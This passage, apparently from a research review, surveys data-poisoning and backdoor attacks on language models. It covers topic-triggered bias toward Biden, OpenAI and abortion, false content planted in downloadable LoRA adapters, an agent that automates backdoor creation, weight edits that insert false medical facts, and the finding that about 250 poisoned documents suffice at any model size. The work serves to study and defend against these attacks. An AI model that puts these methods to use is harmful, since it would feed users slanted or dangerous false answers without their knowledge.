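Yan and colleagues tested the method on Alpaca 7B, a Llama model fine-tuned on the 52,000 examples of the Stanford Alpaca collection. They replaced 520 of them, or 1 percent, with poisoned ones. Each attack aimed for only a subtle change in tone on one topic. They used ChatGPT to write 200 test instructions per topic, worded differently from the training ones, and to judge whether each answer was positive, neutral or negative towards the topic. They used GPT-4 to rate the quality of the answers from 1 to 10. The first five rows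 give the percentage of negative answers.

| | Joe Biden | OpenAI | Abortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Alpaca | 0.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| Alpaca with ordinary answers on the topic added | 0.5 | 4.0 | 8.5 |
| Clean Alpaca, openly told to be negative | 11.0 | 21.0 | 25.5 |
| Poisoned Alpaca | 44.5 | 72.0 | 32.0 |
| The stronger model, openly told to be negative | 44.0 | 76.5 | 34.0 |
| Quality on the topic, clean → poisoned Alpaca | 7.3 → 5.3 | 7.0 → 4.4 | 7.4 → 6.4 |

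Poisoning raised the share of negative answers by 44.5 percentage points for Biden, 66 for OpenAI and 22 for abortion. Adding ordinary answers to the same questions left that share almost unchanged, so extra training on the topic did not cause the increases. The poisoned model came within 5 points of the stronger model that wrote its training answers, even though only the stronger model was given the instruction to be negative. The poisoned model was also more negative than clean Alpaca was when openly told to be negative, because a 7-billion-parameter model of that time followed such instructions poorly.

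Yan and colleagues also tried AutoPoison, a method that attaches the slant to randomly chosen instructions instead of ones about the topic. The share of negative answers was then only 10.5 percent for Biden, 34.5 percent for OpenAI and 22 percent for abortion. The slant transferred best when the poisoned examples were about the trigger topic.

The poisoned model's answers to general instructions scored 5.0 to 5.2 for quality, against 5.1 for clean Alpaca. On the trigger topics, its score dropped by 1.0 to 2.6 points. Yan and colleagues attribute this drop to the bias itself, because the stronger model's quality score also fell, by 2.1 points on Biden, when it received the instruction openly. The GPT-4 judge therefore seems to have marked slanted answers down. Human readers may find the bias harder to notice, since the researchers had difficulty identifying it when they read the answers without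 consulting other sources.

### Does the slant spread to neighbouring topics?

A model that had become negative about politicians or technology companies in general would also score well on the trigger topics. To check for this, Yan and colleagues gave the clean and poisoned models their contrast instructions, which covered nine other subjects for each topic.

The attacks had little effect on answers about other subjects. In the Biden attack, negative answers about Kamala Harris rose from 0 to 1.5 percent, the largest change among nine other well-known people. In the abortion attack, the share of negative answers rose from 7.3 to 10.2 percent for euthanasia and fell by 2.5 points for capital punishment. Only one of the 27 comparisons changed by more than 3 points. In the OpenAI attack, negative answers about DeepMind rose from 6.2 to 11.5 percent. Answers tended to change slightly more for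 subjects closer to the target, and DeepMind was the closest to OpenAI on the list.

Each subject needs its own baseline. The model poisoned against Biden gave negative answers to 36 percent of questions about Donald Trump, compared with 35.5 percent for clean Alpaca. Without that baseline, the 36 percent could look like a serious side effect of the poisoning.

### The same attack on newer models

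Alpaca is old and weak by current standards. In *Propaganda AI*, Min, Pham and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to four later or better-known open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each with LoRA on 100 questions about a public figure, with consistently negative answers, and 100 questions on unrelated subjects, with a mix of positive and negative answers. They then asked each model 100 new questions about the figure and 100 about other things, and used GPT-4o-mini to rate the answers.

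| Model | Negative answers about the figure (%) | Positive answers on other subjects (%) | Smallest possible gap in negative answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 88 | 71 | 59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81 | 66 | 47 |
| Llama 2 7B | 77 | 64 | 41 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 73 | 62 | 35 |

The last column follows from the other two. If 71 percent of Mistral's answers on other subjects were positive, at most 29 percent were negative, so the difference is at least 59 points.

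These rates are higher than most of Alpaca's, but the two experiments are hard to compare. Half of the fine-tuning data here was poisoned, compared with 1 percent in Yan and colleagues' experiment. The control questions were about other subjects, so they don't show how negative each model was about this person before the attack. At least one model, Llama 3.1, may not have been neutral to begin with. In a separate audit of unpoisoned models, Min and colleagues flagged it for consistently negative answers to a question about the same person, while the other models gave mixed answers.

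Little of the slant in the study's answers consisted of false claims that could be checked. About 92 percent of answers about the figure opened with negative framing, and about 87 percent used distancing phrases such as "supposedly influential". The answers also often brought up old controversies that had little to do with the question.

### Who activates a word trigger, and who activates a topic

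The earliest text attacks usually used a meaningless string as the trigger. If the trigger is an ordinary word, users will type it by chance, the model will misbehave, and someone may investigate. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Trojaning Language Models for Fun and Profit*, call this accidental activation "false triggering". To avoid it while still using ordinary words, they tried to make the backdoor activate only when two chosen words both appeared. When the poisoned examples all contained both words, one word alone often activated the backdoor. The model learned to require both only after they added examples that contained just one of the words, paired with normal outputs.

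A secret trigger string doesn't suit an attacker who wants to spread bias, because it hides the slanted answers from the audience too. The trigger has to be something the audience will use without knowing it is a trigger. The attacks by Wallace and colleagues and by Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov were therefore designed around names and phrases that occur naturally, and Yan and colleagues broadened the trigger to whole subjects.

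| Trigger | Example | What activates it | Who activates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret string | "cf" | The exact string | Someone who knows it |
| Common name or phrase | "Apple iPhone" | The phrase itself | Anyone who happens to use those words |
| Topic | Questions about Apple's phones | The subject, in any wording | Anyone who asks about it |

Whether ordinary users activate a backdoor by accident depends on how common its trigger is in their prompts. They will often activate the word trigger "Apple iPhone", for example. A topic trigger has the widest reach, because rephrasing the question doesn't avoid it. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 concerns a particular politician, and a chatbot receives 10 million prompts a day. A trigger on that topic would activate 1,000 times a day without the attacker doing anything more, while a random string might never activate.

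A topic trigger can't be removed from a question without changing the rest of it, so the natural baseline is a clean model's answers to the same prompts.

Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, compared how well the two kinds of trigger produce biased output. Two of their attacks activated on words added to questions about a topic, and three activated on the topic alone. The topics were again Biden, OpenAI and abortion. They assumed that the attacker builds the model and can poison any share of the data, and they tested rates from 5 to 100 percent on Llama 2 7B. GPT-5-nano scored how negative each answer was from 0 to 10, and the researchers rescaled the scores to between 0 and 1. The unpoisoned model averaged 0.13.

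For negative bias, the word-triggered attacks averaged between 0.17 and 0.22, and the topic-triggered ones between 0.21 and 0.48. Neither kind made the model much more positive than it already was. Das and colleagues suggest that a word trigger changes mainly the weights tied to that word, while a topic trigger forces broader changes, but they did not test this directly.

An average score of 0.48 could come from half the answers being extremely hostile or from all of them being moderately critical, so it is not an attack success rate. The word triggers included "honestly" and "btw", which people type every day, so they would not have stayed secret in real use. Much of the advantage of topic triggers over word triggers comes from virtual prompt injection, which scored 0.37 or 0.48 depending on the format of the training answers. GPT-4 wrote those answers, while the other attacks used text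 from Llama 2. When Das and colleagues fine-tuned on the topic in the ordinary way with Llama 2's own answers, the average was 0.21, about the same as for the word triggers.

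## How are triggered answers made false?

A false answer makes at least one claim that a reader could check and find wrong, such as the wrong maximum dose of a drug, whereas a slanted answer can be entirely true. The training is the same for both, but a false claim often has to override something the model has already learned and sometimes has to use exact wording.

### Competing with what the model already knows

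In the example of Quarrow's white lighthouse, the model gave "white" a probability of 0.94 before poisoning and "green" only 0.01. The ratio of two tokens' probabilities depends only on the gap between their raw scores, which here is ln(0.94 ÷ 0.01) ≈ 4.5. The trigger has to close that gap before the model is as likely to write "green" as "white". If the model had learned little about the island and given "white" 0.30 and "green" 0.20, the gap would be only 0.4.

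A claim about something invented, such as a drug that doesn't exist, doesn't compete with any established fact. Biased answers rarely do either, because a model can add a complaint about the island without contradicting anything it has learned.

Some false content, such as a web address, must appear character for character, because one wrong letter breaks it. Other false claims work in any wording. A reader told that the lighthouse is "emerald" gets the same wrong idea as one told that it is "green".

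Some attacks train a model to agree with whatever answer the user suggests, rather than to repeat a fixed false claim. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes small models fine-tuned on factual questions that include the user's guess, such as a question about the capital of Peru with the guess "Quito". In the ordinary training examples, the response is still "Lima". In the poisoned ones, a short trigger phrase comes before the question and the response agrees with the user, whether or not the guess is right. A working backdoor of this kind has a success rate near 100 percent. Without the trigger, the models still answered about 88 percent of questions correctly, so they accepted a wrong suggestion on at most 12 percent. The attack is probably easier than planting a new fact, since the model only has to repeat a wrong answer already in the prompt.

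### False content in downloadable adapters

*The Philosopher's Stone* (Dong, Xue and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker who publishes a LoRA adapter. The attacker has a consumer graphics card, which can train an adapter but not a full model. They choose the trigger and control the training. Because they know roughly what users want from the adapter, such as medical advice, they can guess which phrases those users will type. They cannot see users' prompts or control how users' software picks tokens. The adapter must work well enough on ordinary prompts to attract downloads.

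The triggers were ordinary requests, such as asking for more about a subject. In the general-purpose experiments, the target was a sentence sending the reader to a made-up website. In the Chinese medical experiments, the target was a sentence recommending a made-up drug from a made-up company. Neither target contradicts anything the models had learned, so the experiments measure how well an attacker can insert false content, not replace a known fact.

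The simple version of the attack adds a fixed trigger to some prompts and a fixed sentence to their responses. Dong and colleagues compared it with two other attacks. In the "polished" attack, a stronger language model rewrites the poisoned examples so that the false content reads as a natural part of the answer. In the "fusion" attack, the attacker trains one adapter intensively on the link between trigger and target, then adds its weights to those of a useful adapter someone else made.

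They measured success in two ways:

keyword matching rate = (triggered prompts whose response contains the keyword) ÷ (all triggered prompts)

exact matching rate = (triggered prompts whose response contains the whole target sentence) ÷ (all triggered prompts)

The keyword is the harmful part of the sentence, such as the web address or the drug's name. Any answer that contains the full sentence also contains the keyword, so the exact rate can't be higher than the keyword rate. Dong and colleagues relied mainly on keywords because an attacker cares more about showing the reader the address than the words around it.

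| Poisoning rate | Model | Attack | Keyword matching rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | ChatGLM2 6B | Simple | above 90 |
| 1% | ChatGLM2 6B | Polished | below 20 |
| 5% | LLaMA 13B | Simple | about 50 |
| 5% | LLaMA 13B | Fusion | nearly 100 |
| 5% | LLaMA 33B | Fusion | about 84 |
| 10% | LLaMA 33B | Fusion | about 81 |
| 30% | LLaMA | Simple | close to 100 |

The simple attack was already reliable at one percent of the medical data, which was only 100 examples. The polished attack did much worse on the same data, probably because its sentences varied more. In one polished version of the medical data, 97 percent of the sentences containing the keyword were different from one another. Dong and colleagues concluded that a fixed opening helps a model memorise the keyword that follows, which agrees with Shen and colleagues' account of why the tokens of a fixed sentence bind together.

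The baseline rate is close to zero, because a clean model is unlikely to name a made-up website. Across the poisoned adapters, the keyword appeared in at most 1 percent of responses to untriggered prompts. The adapters also did about as well as clean ones, and sometimes better, on standard truthfulness tests. Like the BadNets validation images, those tests don't contain the trigger.

The simple attack worked better with the trigger at the start of the prompt and the target at the start of the response than with both at the end. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the order of generation, since a target at the start follows only the prompt, while a target at the end also follows a long answer that varies from prompt to prompt. They also cite evidence that models use information in the middle or at the end of a long text less well. But the experiment moved the trigger and the target together,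 and in the general-purpose data their wording also differed between the two positions, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference comes from the trigger's position.

The success rate also depends on how the user words the trigger. When Dong and colleagues had ChatGPT reword one trigger in 20 ways, the keyword matching rate ranged from 95 percent for the wording closest to the original to 6 percent. The ten versions that began with "Please", as the original did, averaged 81 percent, and the other ten averaged 46 percent.

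Merging the adapter with another fine-tuned model can eliminate the effect. The simple attack's adapter, trained at a 30 percent poisoning rate with trigger and target at the start, never produced the website after the researchers merged it with Guanaco, a popular fine-tuned version of LLaMA. The fusion adapter still produced it in 90 to 100 percent of triggered responses, depending on the model's size.

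Dong and colleagues presented the work at a security conference in February 2025, but their main experiments used models from 2023. Later attacks on newer models needed fewer poisoned examples.

### AutoBackdoor

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AutoBackdoor*, had a language-model agent, a program that lets a model work through a task in several steps, carry out the whole attack. The agent chose a natural-sounding trigger, wrote and checked the poisoned examples, and started the fine-tuning. One complete attack took about 21 minutes. They intended the system as a way to test defences, and tried it on three tasks:

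- **Brand recommendation:** when a prompt mentions "fast food", the model recommends McDonald's.
- **Invented fact:** when a prompt asks about AI companies, the model presents McDonald's as one of them.
- **Peer review:** when a scientific paper contains a certain phrase, the model's review recommends "strong accept" whatever the paper's quality.

Only the invented fact is strictly false. Recommending McDonald's is biased, and a "strong accept" review is misleading mainly because the verdict no longer depends on the paper.

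For the first two tasks, Li, Li and colleagues mixed 10, 50, 100 or 200 poisoned examples with 1,000 clean ones from the Alpaca collection. They report these as rates of 1, 5, 10 and 20 percent, although 200 poisoned examples make up 16.7 percent of the 1,200 total. They compared the agent's examples with BadNets-style poisoning. The table shows attack success rates in percent, with the BadNets trigger word placed at random.

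| Task | Model | Attack | 10 examples | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brand | Llama 3.1 8B | BadNets | 60 | 78 | 77 | 95 |
| Brand | Llama 3.1 8B | AutoBackdoor | 61 | 66 | 89 | 96 |
| Brand | Mistral 7B | BadNets | 36 | 75 | 90 | 94 |
| Brand | Mistral 7B | AutoBackdoor | 46 | 74 | 93 | 94 |
| Brand | Qwen 2.5 7B | BadNets | 30 | 64 | 84 | 95 |
| Brand | Qwen 2.5 7B | AutoBackdoor | 31 | 63 | 82 | 95 |
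| Invented fact | Llama 3.1 8B | BadNets | 39 | 96 | 97 | 98 |
| Invented fact | Llama 3.1 8B | AutoBackdoor | 25 | 90 | 95 | 98 |
| Invented fact | Mistral 7B | BadNets | 41 | 90 | 96 | 98 |
| Invented fact | Mistral 7B | AutoBackdoor | 61 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Invented fact | Qwen 2.5 7B | BadNets | 16 | 47 | 53 | 82 |
| Invented fact | Qwen 2.5 7B | AutoBackdoor | 13 | 23 | 44 | 63 |

Each test used only 50 prompts, so a model with a true success rate of 90 percent could easily score anywhere from 82 to 98 percent. Most differences between the two attacks on Llama and Mistral are small enough that they could be due to chance. The natural trigger's advantage is that it occurs in ordinary questions, not that it works more often.

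Qwen learned the brand recommendation as well as the other two models but was much slower to learn the invented fact. According to the paper's text, AutoBackdoor beats two rival attacks there with 100 examples, but the paper's table puts it slightly behind them, at 44 percent against 47 and 49. Qwen's existing knowledge of McDonald's could have slowed its learning, but Llama and Mistral presumably had the same knowledge, and with 50 examples both produced the invented fact more often than the brand recommendation.

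With 10 poisoned examples, the brand attack and the invented-fact attack were about equally strong after subtracting baselines, although their raw rates were 61 and 25 percent. An unpoisoned Llama 3.1 already named McDonald's in 33 percent of its fast-food answers, so poisoning added about 27 percentage points in the brand task. Li, Li and colleagues give no baseline for the invented fact, but a clean model would hardly ever list McDonald's as an AI company, so poisoning probably accounts for almost all of the 25 percent. For four other pairs of product category and brand, such as coffee shops and Starbucks, the clean rates were 26 to 36 percent and the poisoned rates 92 to 95.

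The attack also worked on commercial models that outsiders can fine-tune but not download. Li, Li and colleagues uploaded poisoned examples for the brand task to OpenAI's fine-tuning service. GPT-4o-mini recommended the brand in 47 percent of triggered answers after 10 examples and 98 percent after 100. GPT-4o reached almost 100 percent after 200. The researchers don't report how often either model named the brand before the attack, so GPT-4o-mini may have recommended it in some of the 47 percent anyway.

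Peer review was much harder to poison. The researchers fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,247 pairs of papers and reviews from ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and tested it on 100 other papers. When the training data was poisoned from the start, fewer than 23 percent of triggered reviews recommended "strong accept", even with half the data poisoned. When the model learned from clean reviews first and then poisoned ones, a one-sentence trigger succeeded 8 percent of the time at a 10 percent poisoning rate and 56 percent at a 50 percent rate. A paragraph-long trigger did no better, reaching 51 percent. Li, Li and colleagues suggest that the trigger loses influence in the long text of a paper, but they didn't test shorter papers.

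### What a keyword match counts

In the invented-fact task, Li, Li and colleagues counted an answer as a success if it contained the target name. The four answers below, written for illustration, show how this test can miscount. The attacker wants the model to claim that "McDonald's is a famous AI company", and the keyword is "McDonald's".

| Answer | Keyword match | Exact match | Makes the false claim |
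|---|---|---|---|
| McDonald's is a famous AI company. | yes | yes | yes |
| It is a myth that McDonald's is a famous AI company. | yes | yes | no |
| Some lists include McDonald's, but I can't confirm that it works on AI. | yes | no | no |
| The chain that sells the Big Mac is a leading AI developer. | no | no | yes |

Keyword matching gives a success rate of 75 percent, and exact matching gives 50 percent. Half of the answers make the false claim, so the exact-matching rate is correct, but only because two errors cancel out. Exact matching counts the answer that calls the claim a myth and misses the one that makes the claim in different words.

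In the second step of AutoBackdoor's scoring, a GPT model examines garbled or off-topic outputs and judges whether the name appears in a natural and meaningful context. This removes nonsense but not denials, because the name can appear naturally in a denial. The paper's sample answers make the false claim, so denials probably account for few of the successes, but the paper doesn't report how many.

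Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *MEGen*, were more concerned about successes that a keyword search would miss. They planted a triggered backdoor by editing a model's weights directly, and the model often expressed the harmful content in its own words. One summary of a news article about a former baseball player ended by calling him dangerous and saying that he should be arrested. The researchers therefore searched for keywords first, gave GPT-4 the answers without a match, and then read the remaining failures themselves. By this measure, the attack succeeded 94 percent of the time on a question-answering task after an edit based on five examples. But because GPT-4 and the researchers saw only answers without a keyword match, an answer that contained the keyword and denied the claim would still count as a success.

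Even without denials or paraphrases, the matching rate depends on which keyword the researchers choose. Dong and colleagues' fusion attack on the 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model sometimes reproduced the start of the target sentence but got the web address wrong. At a 5 percent poisoning rate, the matching rate was 96 percent when the keyword was the sentence's opening words, but about 12 points lower when it was the address. The lower figure matters here because users can't reach the attacker's site through a wrong address.

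### False facts without a trigger

Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2023), in *Medical Foundation Models Are Susceptible to Targeted Misinformation Attacks*, wrote false medical facts directly into the weights of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, without using a trigger or poisoned data. Anyone who asked about the subject could therefore get the false answer. Each of their 1,038 test facts replaced a correct association with a wrong one. For example, one edit made insulin, which lowers high blood sugar, a treatment for low blood sugar.

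The method relies on evidence that one type of layer in a language model works partly like a lookup table. The layer receives a vector k that represents the subject, such as insulin, and multiplies it by a weight matrix W to get a vector v that carries facts about the subject. The researchers first search for a vector v′ that makes the false completion likely. They then replace W with

W′ = W + (v′ − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ ÷ [(C⁻¹k)ᵀk]

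where C is a covariance matrix of the layer's keys. Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v′, because the two terms containing C⁻¹k cancel. Other subjects have different keys, so the edit should change their facts much less. The edited matrix held about 1.1 percent of the model's weights. Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts ordinary text, stayed at 7.82.

| Test | Before the edit (%) | After the edit (%) |
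|---|---|---|
| Original prompt: false completion more probable than the true one | 2.4 | 99.7 |
| Paraphrased prompts: the same comparison | 3.9 | 95.0 |
| Related prompts: text closer in meaning to the false fact than before | not applicable | 79.8 |

The paraphrase test used three rewordings of each prompt to check whether the model links the drug with the wrong disease however the question is worded. A high score on the original prompt alone could mean that the model has memorised one sentence. The success rate fell by less than 5 points, so most of the false facts did not depend on the exact sentence used to plant them.

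A thorough test of a triggered backdoor would reword the trigger and the surrounding question separately. Dong and colleagues reworded the trigger, which shows how often users would activate the backdoor. Rewording the question while keeping the trigger fixed would show how well the false claim generalises.

Success in the first two rows means only that the model gives the false completion a higher probability than the true one. If those probabilities are 0.02 and 0.01, the fact counts as a success, although the model would nearly always write something else.

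The third row covers text that the model actually wrote, but uses a looser standard for success. Han and colleagues counted a success if the edited model's text was closer in meaning to the false statement than the original model's text was. An edit with no effect would pass this test about half the time, so the 79.8 percent should be compared with 50 percent.

The model's longer answers also show that an edit can leave related correct facts unchanged. One edit made the model treat ramipril, a drug for high blood pressure, as a treatment for low blood pressure. The model wrote that ramipril works in patients with low blood pressure, but its next sentence mentioned the drug's "hypotensive effects", meaning that it lowers blood pressure. A doctor might notice the contradiction, but a patient probably wouldn't.

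The journal version, *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (Han, Nebelung and colleagues, 2024), compared editing with fine-tuning on the false statements, which is closer to data poisoning. Editing was better at producing the false answer to original and paraphrased prompts, carrying the false fact over to related text, and leaving unrelated answers unchanged. However, the researchers fine-tuned only one layer at a time, so the comparison may understate what ordinary poisoned fine-tuning can do. They also edited Llama 3 with 1,048 false statements based on questions from the US medical licensing exam, after which 36 percent of the model's answers changed. That figure includes every changed answer, whether or not it matched the planted falsehood.

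## What decides how often the trigger works?

Triggers that flip a classifier's label work almost every time, but triggers meant to slant free text have worked on 5 to more than 90 percent of prompts, even within one benchmark. In BackdoorLLM, Li and colleagues planted backdoors with five kinds of trigger in each of four models, using the same fine-tuning settings. The table shows the percentage of triggered prompts that produced the attacker's output. For refusal and misclassification, it shows the range across the four models.

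| Trigger | Steering, Llama 2 7B | Steering, Llama 2 13B | Steering, Llama 3 8B | Steering, Mistral 7B | Refusal | Misclassification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None planted (clean model) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0–1 | 51–57 |
| One made-up word (BadNets) | 65 | 74 | 85 | 92 | 92–95 | 100 |
| "Discussing OpenAI" | 14 | 82 | 39 | 73 | 91–99 | 95–100 |
| "Current year: 2024" | 5 | 13 | 13 | 9 | 45–93 | 91–100 |
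| One of these three at random | 19 | 28 | 15 | 12 | 90–96 | 88–100 |
| All three together | 63 | 89 | 91 | 80 | 82–90 | 96–100 |

In the misclassification task, the model labels a sentence as positive or negative, and the attacker wants one particular label regardless of the sentence. Clean models already gave that label on 51 to 57 percent of the same prompts, presumably because it was correct for about half of the sentences. The BadNets trigger therefore added only 43 to 49 percentage points. In sentiment steering, where clean models almost never gave the attacker's output, it added 63 to 91 points.

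Sentiment steering in this benchmark is also a narrower task than its name suggests. In one published example, the question is how technology has improved communication, and the poisoned model's answer opens with "You are stupid!" The other examples of success open with the same insult. A stock opening is much closer to a fixed string than to a slanted account of a politician, so the rates of 65 to 92 percent are weak evidence of how reliably a trigger can produce subtle bias.

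A stock refusal is also a fixed opening, yet it appeared more often than the insult in three of the four models under the BadNets trigger. The gap is far wider for "Current year: 2024", which produced the refusal in 45 to 93 percent of prompts and the insult in 5 to 13 percent. Llama 2 13B refused 93 percent of prompts containing the phrase but insulted the user in only 13 percent, so it had clearly learned to detect the trigger. Li and colleagues suggest that numbers make weak triggers because they have little distinctive meaning, but that can't fully explain the gap. A more likely reason is that chat models have already learned to refuse some requests and to avoid insulting people, so learning the refusal takes a smaller change. The published examples for this trigger also give the year as 2023, so some training and test prompts may not have matched.

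When each poisoned example contained one of the three triggers, chosen at random, steering succeeded only 12 to 28 percent of the time. Each trigger then appeared in about a third as many examples, and one of the three was the weak year phrase.

Some of these percentages come from few answers. The researchers drew 200 test instructions, but the 5 percent for Llama 2 7B is 5.08 in the original table, which isn't a whole number of answers out of 200. It equals 3 out of 59, and several other steering figures for that model also fit about 60 answers. With so few answers, a rate of 65 percent would have a margin of error of about 12 points, so the difference between 65 and 74 percent could be due to chance.

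### More poisoned examples, up to a ceiling

Yan and colleagues measured how the success of a topic trigger grows with the number of poisoned examples. In the Biden attack, 26 poisoned examples (0.05 percent of the data) raised the share of negative answers from 0 to 26 percent. The share was 40 percent with 52 examples and 44.5 percent with 520, and it rose no further with 1,040.

The curve levels off because some questions leave no room for a biased answer. The test included plain factual questions and requests for the opposite of what the attacker wants, such as one to introduce Biden's key achievements. The model can respond negatively to these requests only by answering badly.

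One estimate of the ceiling is how often the stronger model, which wrote the poisoned answers, was negative when openly told to be. The poisoned model's rate was 101 percent of the way from clean Alpaca's rate to that ceiling for Biden, 94 percent for OpenAI and 92 percent for abortion. By this measure the three attacks worked about equally well, although their raw success rates ranged from 32 to 72 percent.

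Yan and colleagues attribute the differences between topics to the pretraining data. People have argued about abortion for decades, so the data contains a lot about it, while OpenAI is a recent subject and opinions about it are easier to override. However, the stronger model ranked the topics in the same order without any poisoned training. It also wrote the poisoned answers, so probably only about a third of those on abortion were negative in the first place, and Alpaca may have copied that proportion. The stronger model's own prior could still have limited how many were negative.

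The same paper tested a second attack, whose hidden instruction told the model to insert a harmless line that prints a fixed word into any Python code it wrote. The stronger model, which set the ceiling, did this 95.7 percent of the time when openly told to, but the poisoned Alpaca did so only 39.6 percent of the time after 520 poisoned examples. The attack had no effect below a poisoning rate of 0.5 percent and levelled off only at 2 percent.

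Yan and colleagues suggest three reasons. The model was trained to write whole programs but tested on completing partial ones. The line could appear anywhere in the code, so the model had no stable pattern to learn. The line also had nothing to do with the request. A fixed string is therefore not always easier to plant than a slant. It helps if the string always appears in the same place, as the refusals and insults in BackdoorLLM did.

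How often the trigger works also depends on how much the model learns from each poisoned example. *PoisonForge* (2026) tested backdoors that activate on a type of task and make the model mention a chosen name, place or year. Success depended most on how often the target appeared in each poisoned example. With five mentions per example, 10 poisoned examples could be enough. Because the loss is a sum over response tokens, each repetition of the target adds another training signal for it.

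Once a model has learned to link the trigger to the target behavior, more poisoned examples of the same kind often make the trigger only slightly more reliable. In BackdoorLLM, the BadNets trigger made a model comply with harmful requests 83 percent of the time after 100 poisoned examples and 88 percent after 400.

### What the model already tends to write

The effect of a given amount of poison can depend on the direction of the slant. Das and colleagues ran their five attacks both for and against each topic, with 5, 33, 50 or 100 percent of the training data poisoned. Half of the experiments used training answers that were slanted throughout, and the other half put an ordinary answer before the slanted one.

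The table averages the results over the topics and shares. The scores are again mean negativity from 0 to 1, not success rates. The clean model scored 0.13, so a successful negative attack should score well above that, and a successful positive attack should score below it. Each cell gives the result for slanted answers alone, then for slanted answers that followed an ordinary answer.

| Attack | What activates it | Aiming for negative | Aiming for positive |
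|---|---|---|---|
| Composite | Several words spread across the prompt | 0.21, 0.17 | 0.11, 0.12 |
| EmbedX | A word whose internal representation the attacker has adjusted | 0.22, 0.21 | 0.12, 0.12 |
| Virtual prompt injection | The topic | 0.37, 0.48 | 0.11, 0.11 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | The topic | 0.21, 0.21 | 0.13, 0.14 |
| Preference training | The topic | 0.29, 0.26 | 0.15, 0.15 |

Every attack meant to make the model more negative did so, but no attack meant to make it more positive scored below 0.10. Preference training, which makes one answer more likely relative to another, left the model slightly more negative when the attacker wanted it more positive. Das and colleagues attribute this to the training pairs, in which the rejected answer was the model's own. That answer was usually favourable already, so it differed little from the preferred one.

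To explain the wider pattern, they measured how probable the unpoisoned model found the two sets of training answers. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 5 means that the model gave the tokens a typical probability of one fifth, so a lower number means more predictable text. The likelihood margin compares a negative answer y⁻ with a positive answer y⁺ to the same prompt x:

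M = log p(y⁻ | x) − log p(y⁺ | x)

| Topic | Perplexity, positive answers | Perplexity, negative answers | Margin M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 6.07 | 5.59 | 9.77 |
| Joe Biden | 7.24 | 5.39 | 18.89 |
| OpenAI | 7.53 | 6.03 | 21.52 |

The negative answers were more predictable on all three topics, so the model had less to learn. A margin of 18.89 makes the whole negative answer about 160 million times as probable as the positive one, but the difference per token is modest. For Biden, the typical probability per token was about 0.19 for negative answers and 0.14 for positive ones, a difference that compounds to the full margin over about 64 tokens.

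The order of the margins matches the order of strength for virtual prompt injection with slanted answers alone, which averaged about 0.23 for abortion, 0.42 for Biden and 0.49 for OpenAI. But when an ordinary answer came first, all three topics averaged about 0.49, which the margins do not predict. Three topics are also too few to establish a trend.

Another difficulty with the explanation is that Llama 2's own answers scored only 0.13, though they might be expected to be negative if negative text about these topics is more natural for the model. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts an existing answer, and a model can predict a critical paragraph well but still very rarely begin one.

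The scoring scale may explain much of the difference between the two directions. Das and colleagues told the judge to score negativity from none to extreme, with supportive answers at the bottom. A neutral answer has no negativity, so it could score the same as a supportive one. Even an attack that made every answer supportive could lower the average score by at most 0.13.

Yan and colleagues used a judge that sorted answers into positive, neutral and negative, and found that positive steering worked. The first three rows below show the percentage of positive answers. The last two show each attack's increase in the target rate as a share of the largest possible increase, which is 100 minus the clean model's rate.

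| | Joe Biden | OpenAI | Abortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Alpaca | 82.5 | 82.0 | 35.5 |
| Poisoned Alpaca | 93.0 | 97.0 | 73.0 |
| Stronger model, openly told to be positive | 98.0 | 97.5 | 83.5 |
| Room filled, positive attack (%) | 60 | 83 | 58 |
| Room filled, negative attack (%) | 45 | 70 | 24 |

Clean Alpaca was already so favourable to Biden and OpenAI that the positive attack could add only 10.5 and 15 points, respectively. On abortion, where there was more room for an increase, positive poisoning added 37.5 points, compared with 22 for the negative attack. The evidence that models are hard to slant positively therefore comes mainly from cases where the clean model was already positive or scores were already near the top of the scale.

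In *PoisonForge*, when the attacker wanted the model to name something, targets that appeared more often in pretraining text tended to be easier to elicit. This is compatible with Yan and colleagues' suggestion that little-discussed subjects are easier to slant, because a model trained on many mentions of a name can readily produce it while still describing the person as it usually does.

The PoisonForge experiments also show that a model can learn examples without learning the category they belong to. When the target was any name in a group of 86, the poisoned models produced only 4 to 9 different names, mostly the two or three they had seen in the poisoned data. But for years and locations, category targets sometimes succeeded more often than fixed ones.

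### Does the number or the share matter?

Researchers used to describe the amount of poison as a percentage of the training data. This made large models look safer, because developers train them on more text and the same percentage requires far more poison. Souly and colleagues tested whether the percentage was the right measure.

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. For the two smallest sizes, they also tried half and double that amount of clean text. The training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger. They trained three models in each configuration, 72 in total.

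One hundred poisoned documents did not create a working backdoor, but 250 did at every model size, even though the largest model had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers measured success as the rise in perplexity when the trigger was present, and counted a rise above 50 as clearly degraded text. By the end of training, the rise exceeded 200. The backdoors also emerged at similar points in training across model sizes, especially with 500 documents.

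The same pattern appeared in two other tasks. To test the switch from English to German, Souly and colleagues resumed pretraining a 6.9-billion-parameter model at poisoning rates from 0.1 to 5 percent. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference if the number of poisoned examples stayed the same. They got similar results for both tasks when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service.

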